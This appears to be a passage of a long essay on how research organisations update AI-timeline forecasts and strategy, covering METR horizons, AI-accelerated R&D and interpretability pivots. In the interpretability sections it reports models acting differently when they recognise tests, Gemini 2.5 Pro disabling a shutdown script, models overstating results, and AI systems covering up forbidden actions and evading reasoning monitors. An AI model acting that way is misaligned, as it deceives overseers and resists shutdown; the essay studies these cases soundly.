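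Forecasts raise the same problem, because forecasters read the same news and one another's work. An institute that updated on the measurements behind the AI Futures Project's November forecast, and then again on the forecast itself, would count much of the same evidence twice.

The error can also grow as people in a group respond to each other's estimates. Suppose Ana and Ben both put 30% on early arrival, and Ana sees evidence that raises her estimate to 40%. Ben has not seen the evidence, but he trusts Ana and also moves to 40%. If Ana treats his change as independent evidence as strong as her own, she moves to 51%. If Ben follows her again and she repeats the mistake, she reaches 62%. She has then counted one modest piece of evidence three times, and her estimate is above the institute's threshold as a result.

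Ana could have avoided this by asking Ben what he had learned that she did not already know. Agreement between experts is still evidence when they have studied different things or examined the same data independently. But the institute should ask what each expert believed before hearing from the others, and several may not remember.

### Time passing without arrival

If nothing happens, that is evidence too. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone searching a desk with eight drawers for a letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in the desk and is equally likely to be in any drawer. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* shows that after k empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − k)/(10 − k). That chance falls to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. The chance of finding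 the letter in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 33% after seven empty drawers.

A forecast of arrival by a fixed date behaves the same way. Suppose the institute spreads its 30% evenly over the five years to the end of 2031, and learns only that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

| Years passed without arrival | Chance of arrival by the end of 2031 | Chance of arrival in the next year |
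|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 26% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.9% |

If the institute still says 30% after one uneventful year, it has in effect become more confident in early arrival. To justify this, it would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. It may well have such evidence, since AI can advance quickly in a year without transforming the world, but it should be able to say what the evidence is.

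If the organisation considers starting another five-year programme at the end of 2027, it needs the chance of arrival by the end of 2032. That period includes an extra year, so the chance may be no lower than the 30% it started with. A forecaster for whom AI is "always five years away" may be failing to learn, or may see roughly the same risk every year and keep moving the end of the forecast period.

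### Weak signals that add up

An institute that knows about all these errors may overcorrect by dismissing any new signal that could not change the plan by itself. But two of the weaker signals described earlier, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4 if they are independent. The first would raise the institute's estimate from 30% to 46%, the second to 63%, and a third to 77%. Watching for only one of them is worth nothing, but watching for all three is worth about 1.7 units, slightly more than watching for the single strong signal.

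In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa argues that small changes of mind should be common. If a belief starts at 50% and moves only in steps of 1 percentage point, it takes about 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. A belief that starts at the institute's 30% takes 2,100 steps on average.

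Critics replied that evidence may arrive in a few large pieces. If the steps were 10 points each, a belief that started at 50% would need only about 25 of them. Kwa and one critic eventually agreed that the right number of changes depends on how the evidence arrives. They also agreed that the best forecasters make many small changes, and that rounding these off makes their forecasts worse. But they advised against aiming for a 1-point change every week.

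*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An institute may therefore overreact to each week's announcements and still respond too slowly when something important happens.

The institute can guard against this by recording its estimate separately from its decision. When a weak signal raises the estimate from 30% to 46%, it should record 46% and continue its foundational work. If it leaves the estimate at 30% because the plan hasn't changed, it will start from 30% again at the next signal, and could see ten such signals in a row without reaching its threshold.

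## Signals about the pace of AI progress

Each existing measure of AI progress covers only part of what the example institute wants to know. Some reveal a change before a new model goes on sale, and others only months afterwards. Most concern software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The institute cares about when AI will transform the world, so it also has to judge how well progress on these tasks predicts that.

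### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six tries at every task, fits a curve relating success rate to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

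A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes people, and the model itself usually finishes much faster. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires have little background in each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

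In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One reason is a shortage of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the others. On this set, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks. If METR replaced them with 50 new 32-hour tasks and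 had two specialists complete each one, the specialists would spend 3,200 hours on them.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more dependable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The choice of tasks affects the trend more than uncertainty in the human times does. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

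Some doublings of a model's time horizon require less improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so models could lengthen their horizons across that range without improving much. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length.

An error in today's measured horizon would change the dates in a plan by only a few months. Suppose transformative AI needed a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at the current rate. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter, it would take four months more. It matters much more that nobody knows which horizon would be enough. The trend would reach one working month in less than 10 months and ten working years in about 34 months.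 All these dates fall within the example institute's five years, so a more exact measurement of today's horizon would not help it choose a programme. The institute needs to know whether the trend will continue, and whether AI that completes long, checkable tasks can also transform the world.

### Pretraining loss

A company usually trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went. It uses the probability p that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

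loss = −(average of log p)

A language model's loss falls as it gets better at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that it was key to understanding AI progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

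A company can measure loss before it has finished a model, so loss could be the earliest signal. But outsiders have to wait until the company decides to publish it. OpenAI's trend broke in February, and the public learned of it nine months later.

Loss also leaves out everything the second stage adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan made the same general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An organisation that watched only this measure would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

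There are at least three possible explanations for the break. AI may be speeding up research on pretraining. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. Ord suspects a fault in the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during the period, and it tested them on a small amount of data.

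The next few models should help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. Two broad indices of capability show no similar break so far. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch. So an organisation should not assume that models' usefulness is now growing seven times as fast.

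### AI research done by AI

If AI speeds up AI research, progress could become faster than in any earlier trend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

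The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the figures but argued in a reply that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet the benefit to users is still unclear. He expects humans to keep the work that falls between tasks, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand it over.

The 26% figure also makes later reports weaker evidence that AI is coming early, because the earlier figures already provided much of that evidence. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The example institute had thought a report that AI does most of a company's research would be four times as likely if AI is coming early than if it is coming late. If such a report now has a 95% chance of appearing in the early case and 70% in the late one,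 it would raise the institute's estimate of the chance that AI is coming early from 30% to only 37%.

METR tried to measure directly how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result surprised at least one well-informed forecaster. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and outsiders can't check the conclusion.

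In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra worked out what a doubling implies for Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI improves only the algorithms, they have to advance more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra estimates two to three times after allowing for uncertainty. Better algorithms, in turn, come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If these matter equally, then

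rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiments)

If the number of experiments doesn't increase, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out faster, so Cotra raised the figure to about ten. Each researcher would then do about ten days' work each day.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, but their estimate is weak confirmation. METR noted in its July 2026 analysis of research spending that earlier reports of such self-estimates advised treating them with great caution. The amount of code produced is not much better as evidence. One Anthropic model led to an eightfold increase in the code the company's staff merged, but nobody knows how much research that represents.

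In a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR also randomly gave people one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment doesn't rely on self-reports, but it covers one task and compares the two models only with each other, so it doesn't estimate the benefit over working without AI.

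Models have done much worse in tests of the inventive part of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. Tests like this are hard to repeat because later models are likely to have each discovery in their training data.

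*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had studied those questions rejected both results. These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because AI could make research much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. The supply of good ideas might then limit further acceleration.

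### Expert panels and prices

Surveys of experts give much later dates than the trends do. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asking when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

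That date depends on the last occupation to be automated, so a panel member could expect AI to automate AI research soon and still answer 2050. The members also answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. A panel therefore gives poor early warning, but it is more useful as a check on an organisation whose staff all read the same forecasts, especially if the panel explains its reasons.

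Market prices change faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reasoned that the price of computing power should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. He thought prices might be starting to rise, but AI companies' revenue was harder to interpret because most of its acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

| Measure | When it can show a change | Decision it can help with |
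|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Before a model is complete, if the company publishes it | Whether to prepare for much stronger models within about a year |
| AI's share of research inside companies | During development, if the company publishes it | Whether to plan for progress that speeds itself up |
| Time horizons | Weeks or months after release | Whether to build specialised software or leave the work to general models |
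| Tests of open-ended research | Months after release | Whether to keep training people to do theoretical work |
| Expert panels | Months after the experts answer | How to divide money between early and late arrival |

### The swings of 2025 and 2026

AI timelines shortened in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and some people thought progress was about to jump. Greenblatt (2025) says in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* that there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have taken time horizons to eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), took GPT-5's results as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. By the end of the year, the Metaculus forecast had moved later by more than two years, and 80,000 Hours soon loosened its own wording.

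But measured progress had sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time for horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Forecasts grew longer because people had hoped for or feared something even faster.

Opinion about the pace of progress shifted again within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15. Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published in March, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to her January median. The November figure came from harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that her first forecast may have been better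 than it looked in March.

The third shift in expectations was larger. In November, METR's report on Anthropic and its new capability measurements led many people, including the AI Futures Project, to sharply shorten their AI timelines.

Suppose an institute with the example's payoffs had begun 2025 running its foundational programme and had converted each change in mood into a probability of arrival within five years. Its estimates might have been 55% in early 2025, 45% at the end of the year, 55% in spring 2026 and 75% that November. If it had always run whichever programme looked better, it would have switched to applied work, back to foundational work, and then to applied work again, losing 36 units over the three switches. If it had waited for its estimate to pass 60%, it would have switched once, in November, and lost 12 units.

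An institute that moved to applied work in early 2025 and stayed there would also have lost 12, and would now have well over a year's experience of that work. Going back was the worst of the three moves. The doubling time was getting shorter throughout, so it gave no reason to go back.

### ARIA's change of plan

In late 2025, while many forecasters were pushing their AI timelines back, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, decided that AI was moving faster than its plans allowed. Its Safeguarded AI programme develops tools for proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. ARIA had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI that could use these tools, but it cancelled that phase in November, shortly before applications closed.

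David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he had expected by then, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than to one release. That is a much better basis for a decision, but the results are not independent of each other, because companies share methods and METR used largely the same tasks throughout.

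From this he inferred that general models would soon have many of the capabilities he had wanted the team to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them. He needed to know whether general models would learn to write code and proofs sooner than a new team could build something better. METR's tasks are fairly good evidence about this, because a computer can check a proof just as it can check most of the software in METR's tests. Since he did not need to know when transformative AI would arrive, ARIA could reasonably speed up while forecasts of AGI were moving later.

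ARIA nearly didn't stop the selection process, even though Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. He says it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the process so late. When he mentioned his doubts to two colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, followed by the chief executive.

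His beliefs had therefore changed enough to undermine the plan before anyone considered changing it. If the conversation had happened a month later, applicants and reviewers would have spent that month on a competition that would probably have had no winner. A rule for reconsidering the plan would have made ARIA less dependent on a chance remark. But once someone raised the question, the people with authority to decide could settle it in two conversations.

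ARIA kept the programme's overall aim and put its effort into the tools themselves, which it now wanted to extend to software, hardware and the oversight of AI systems that do research. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security. He planned to release the tools for free so that AI companies could use them to train better models, which would then make the tools more valuable. Faster progress in general AI, which had made the old plan less useful, would help the new one.

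Events since then have mostly supported his inference. Horizons have risen from about five hours to as many as 27. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This is close to the work that ARIA had expected general models to take over. The project doesn't show that a specialised team would have added nothing, and Dalrymple didn't say when he expected the capabilities to appear, so his forecast is hard to score.

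### Whether checkable tasks predict the rest

ARIA's decision concerned work that a computer can check. The example institute's decision depends on whether progress on that kind of work will spread to all other kinds, and researchers disagree about whether it will.

On one view, AI progress in coding will carry over to tasks that are harder to score, because AI research is itself mostly coding and experiments. Once AI can do that work, it will also help researchers improve its performance on the harder-to-score tasks. METR's November results give this view some support, since models were improving on those tasks as well. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive.

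Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also think the timing of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on capability.

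A plausible explanation for the first of these claims is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can reward the right answer thousands of times, which it can't easily do for choosing a research direction. Epoch AI studied whether capabilities have accelerated and found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, but warned that capabilities in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

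*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies with estimates based on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as benchmark horizons do, they would trail by about 18 months. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

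Both sides expect horizons on checkable tasks to keep rising, so another doubling would do little to settle the argument. The example institute would learn more from tests that AI now fails. The sceptics' case for a long delay in AI research would be much weaker if models began to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, or to invent training methods that matched the best recent human ones. It would be stronger if horizons doubled several more times while models made little progress on either task.

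The claim about institutions needs different evidence, such as how quickly companies reorganise their work around AI. It also matters more to some plans than to others. A group that develops safeguards for AI companies has to be ready when AI automates those companies' research, even if the wider economy takes twenty years to change. A group that studies how governments should respond to mass unemployment could accept all of METR's measurements and still have time for a ten-year programme.

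## Signals about the organisation's own impact

The example institute could be right about when transformative AI will arrive and still have little or no impact. Its theory might not work, or AI companies might find it too slow or expensive to use. Even if companies used it, the institute might make little difference because another group would soon have produced the same theory.

The institute's figure of 100 units for foundational work in the late case already allows for these risks. Suppose the theory is worth 500 units if it works, companies use it and nobody else would have produced it in time. The institute puts the chance that the theory works at 50%, the chance that companies then use it at 80%, and the chance that nobody else would have produced it in time at 50%:

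0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 500 = 100

At a 30% chance of early arrival, applied work is worth 49 units, or 37 after the switching cost. Foundational work is worth less than 37 once its value in the late case drops below about 49, which happens if any one of the three chances falls by slightly more than half. For example, if the institute comes to think its theory has less than a 24% chance of working, it should switch to applied work, even though its view of AI has not changed.

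The institute's impact depends partly on when someone else would have done the same work. If another group would have finished the same theory two years later, the institute has only made it available two years sooner. That helps a lot if companies need the theory during those two years, and very little otherwise. ARIA made this kind of judgement when it decided that general AI models would soon supply the capability it was about to pay for.

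### Why the evidence is hard to get

Foundational work takes about five years to produce useful results, so by the time it has clearly failed, the institute will have spent most of the money. The institute also can't observe what would have happened without its work. If AI companies adopt safer methods, they might have done so anyway.

The people who understand the work best are usually the ones doing it, but they may put more into it when it goes badly, as Staw's students did. Suppose the institute's theorists would report encouraging progress 95% of the time if the theory is going to work, and 80% of the time if it isn't. Their good news has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and raises the chance that the theory works from 50% to 54%. Their bad news has a ratio of 5% to 20%, or 1/4, and lowers the chance from 50% to 20%, which is enough to justify a switch. An organisation should therefore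 pay much more attention when its staff lose hope than when they are enthusiastic.

Other evidence can stand in for a final result. The institute can compare its method with the simplest alternative to see how much the method adds. It can ask its theorists to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. It can count the outsiders who use its work without being paid or asked to, and check whether other groups have reached the same results independently. Each of these can mislead. Companies may adopt a tool because it is convenient, and a method that beats the alternatives today may fail on future AI systems.

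### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team studies the inner workings of AI models. It used to aim to reverse-engineer models fully, that is, to explain everything a model computes in terms people can follow. In December 2025 the team announced that over the previous year it had shifted to work with measurable benefits. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an unusually frank account of why.

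The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully interpret, such as one that is active when the text mentions a particular city. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from a few of these parts. Researchers scored autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt it with a given number of parts, and the team found designs that scored better.

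In the first six months after the paper that popularised sparse autoencoders, the team learned little about whether the method could make models readable. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how to interpret a better but imperfect one. The team could have improved the score for years without finding out whether the plan was working.

The team now relies on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run today and that track progress towards a larger goal they can't yet test. For example, researchers want to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A suitable proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour. The team judges a proxy task by whether success would convince researchers that they were closer to the larger goal.

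A research team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and got mostly poor results. The team had predicted that a classifier built from the autoencoders' readable parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did badly at making models forget things. They were good at discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it knows facts about a person. The team did not consider them useless, but cut back its work on them because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

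Neel Nanda gave another influential example the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then used a technique called steering: they found a pattern in the model's activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that they would help.

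Comparing a complicated method with a simple one can partly replace the missing comparison group. If the simple method does just as well, the years spent on the complicated one have not improved results on that task. The team had a similar experience when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need interpretability tools.

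Researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any more careful deception. Google DeepMind recommends looking regularly for ways in which success at a task might not advance its goal, and changing the task when it doesn't.

### Which beliefs the new plan depends on

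The team also considers which of its beliefs the plan depends on. One is that its main priority is to make AGI go well, though it says it would take roughly the same approach with other practical goals. Another is that its work should pay off within about ten years. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want regular feedback, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. It also thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough to make work that pays off by then especially valuable.

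The plan would therefore survive a moderate change in AI timelines. It is more vulnerable to evidence that feedback on current models is a poor guide to future ones. The team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. If those systems worked very differently, many of the team's proxy tasks would have measured the wrong thing.

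The team also limits open-ended exploration. It aims to get a good indication within two weeks of whether a new direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. The two-week mark is a target and a time to check in, so researchers can continue if they still have ideas or see progress. They should set the period in advance and preferably discuss the results with someone outside the project. If they still have no proxy task when the period ends, the team recommends only one extension, also with a time limit. Work with slower experiments, such as developing new model designs, needs longer periods.

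The limit applies to single lines of work. The example institute could not judge a five-year theory in two weeks, but it could use a similar check on one approach to proving a result the theory needs.

### Anthropic's team makes a similar change

On 3 December 2026, a year after the DeepMind announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into readable components and explaining how these work together, but over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

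Many of the reasons for the shift concern changes in the models. Researchers can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These reasons would favour the shift even if full reverse-engineering had been going well.

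The team's own results are another reason to change plans. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this translation, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One copy of a model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. This measure of accuracy resembles the score from which the DeepMind team learned so little, but the researchers also tested the descriptions on a practical task. AI agents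 investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. A technical score can be useful for training a tool even if it is a poor measure of the tool's usefulness.

An organisation should separate reasons about its own progress from reasons about the world, because different evidence would overturn each kind. If Anthropic's team had changed course only because reverse-engineering was difficult, a breakthrough would be a good reason to go back. But it also changed course because Anthropic needs better monitoring now, and a breakthrough that took five years to become useful would not remove that need. Google DeepMind also had both kinds of reason, as it was disappointed with the field's progress and newer models had given it more interesting behaviour to study.

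Two leading teams reached similar conclusions about full reverse-engineering, but not independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence against it than it may look. The DeepMind team used the work of Lindsey's team as its main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of its announcement. Both teams had also seen the same methods run into problems.

Those methods may have been the problem. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so nobody could read the neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that they misread the early evidence for this, some of which he had helped to produce. From preliminary checks of one modern language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, and that only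 2% to 4% are still unclear to him. A 2023 study from a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and not everyone is convinced, as The Information's headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* shows. If he is right, the poor results of sparse autoencoders are little evidence about whether people can fully understand a network. But his percentages depend on what counts as one job, as he acknowledges, and a high percentage does not show that anyone can use the neurons to catch a deceptive model. The DeepMind team's standard applies here too. The case for returning to reverse-engineering would be much stronger if reading neurons directly beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

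### MIRI's three revisions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has revised its strategy more drastically than either of these teams. For years it mainly did mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, which it called agent foundations. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) announced that it would also explore new research directions, with more experiments and software engineering.

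MIRI explained this change by saying that its picture of the strategic situation had changed and that it could now support a larger team. It did not present the change as a response to failure, and it kept working on agent foundations. It hoped to hire about ten researchers and engineers over two years, and if it succeeded, it expected its annual budget to grow from about $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019. In a footnote, it warned donors that an experiment means "most things tried don't work", and that they should not expect immediate success.

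In the appeal, MIRI also explained how it thought its research might help. It worked backwards from a good long-term future to the conditions that would most plausibly lead there: a careful project had a lead in building AGI, its developers understood how their system worked, and the field had chosen an approach that made such understanding possible. MIRI meant its research to help with the choice of approach. It did not think any existing project met all its conditions for a careful one. Its research could therefore have succeeded and still had little effect if the companies that built advanced AI were less careful or chose a different approach.

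In its December 2020 update, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017. Nate Soares, then its executive director, judged that the effort had largely failed, because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

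Each of these explanations calls for a different response. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team might still succeed with the same ideas. If the problem was too hard, a better-funded or longer effort might help, but perhaps not before advanced AI arrived. If the theory was wrong, nobody should continue the work. MIRI could be justified in stopping without knowing which explanation was true, but other researchers would need to know before deciding whether to take up the work.

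Because MIRI had kept most of its new research private by default since 2018, outsiders could not tell how well it was going before Soares's verdict, and they can't easily check whether MIRI stopped too early. The verdict still deserves considerable weight. The people who gave it had designed the programme and had raised money and hired staff for it, so they had good reason to hope it would succeed.

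Donors' enthusiasm was a much weaker signal. The 2017 appeal passed the last of its three targets before the end of December. This showed that MIRI could persuade people to support the research, but gave no evidence about whether the research would work.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. It thought that research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers had been more willing to discuss extreme risks from AI after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 than it had expected.

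Together, these reasons could justify the change even if neither was enough alone. The example institute's foundational programme is worth 24 units more than its applied one, and switching would lose another 12, so a switch needs a combined change of more than 36. The institute should switch if foundational work becomes worth 20 units less and applied work 20 units more, but not if only one of these happens. It would then need to keep checking both beliefs. In MIRI's case, political interest in AI risk could fade without making its old research any more promising.

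### Whether early tests drive out ambitious research

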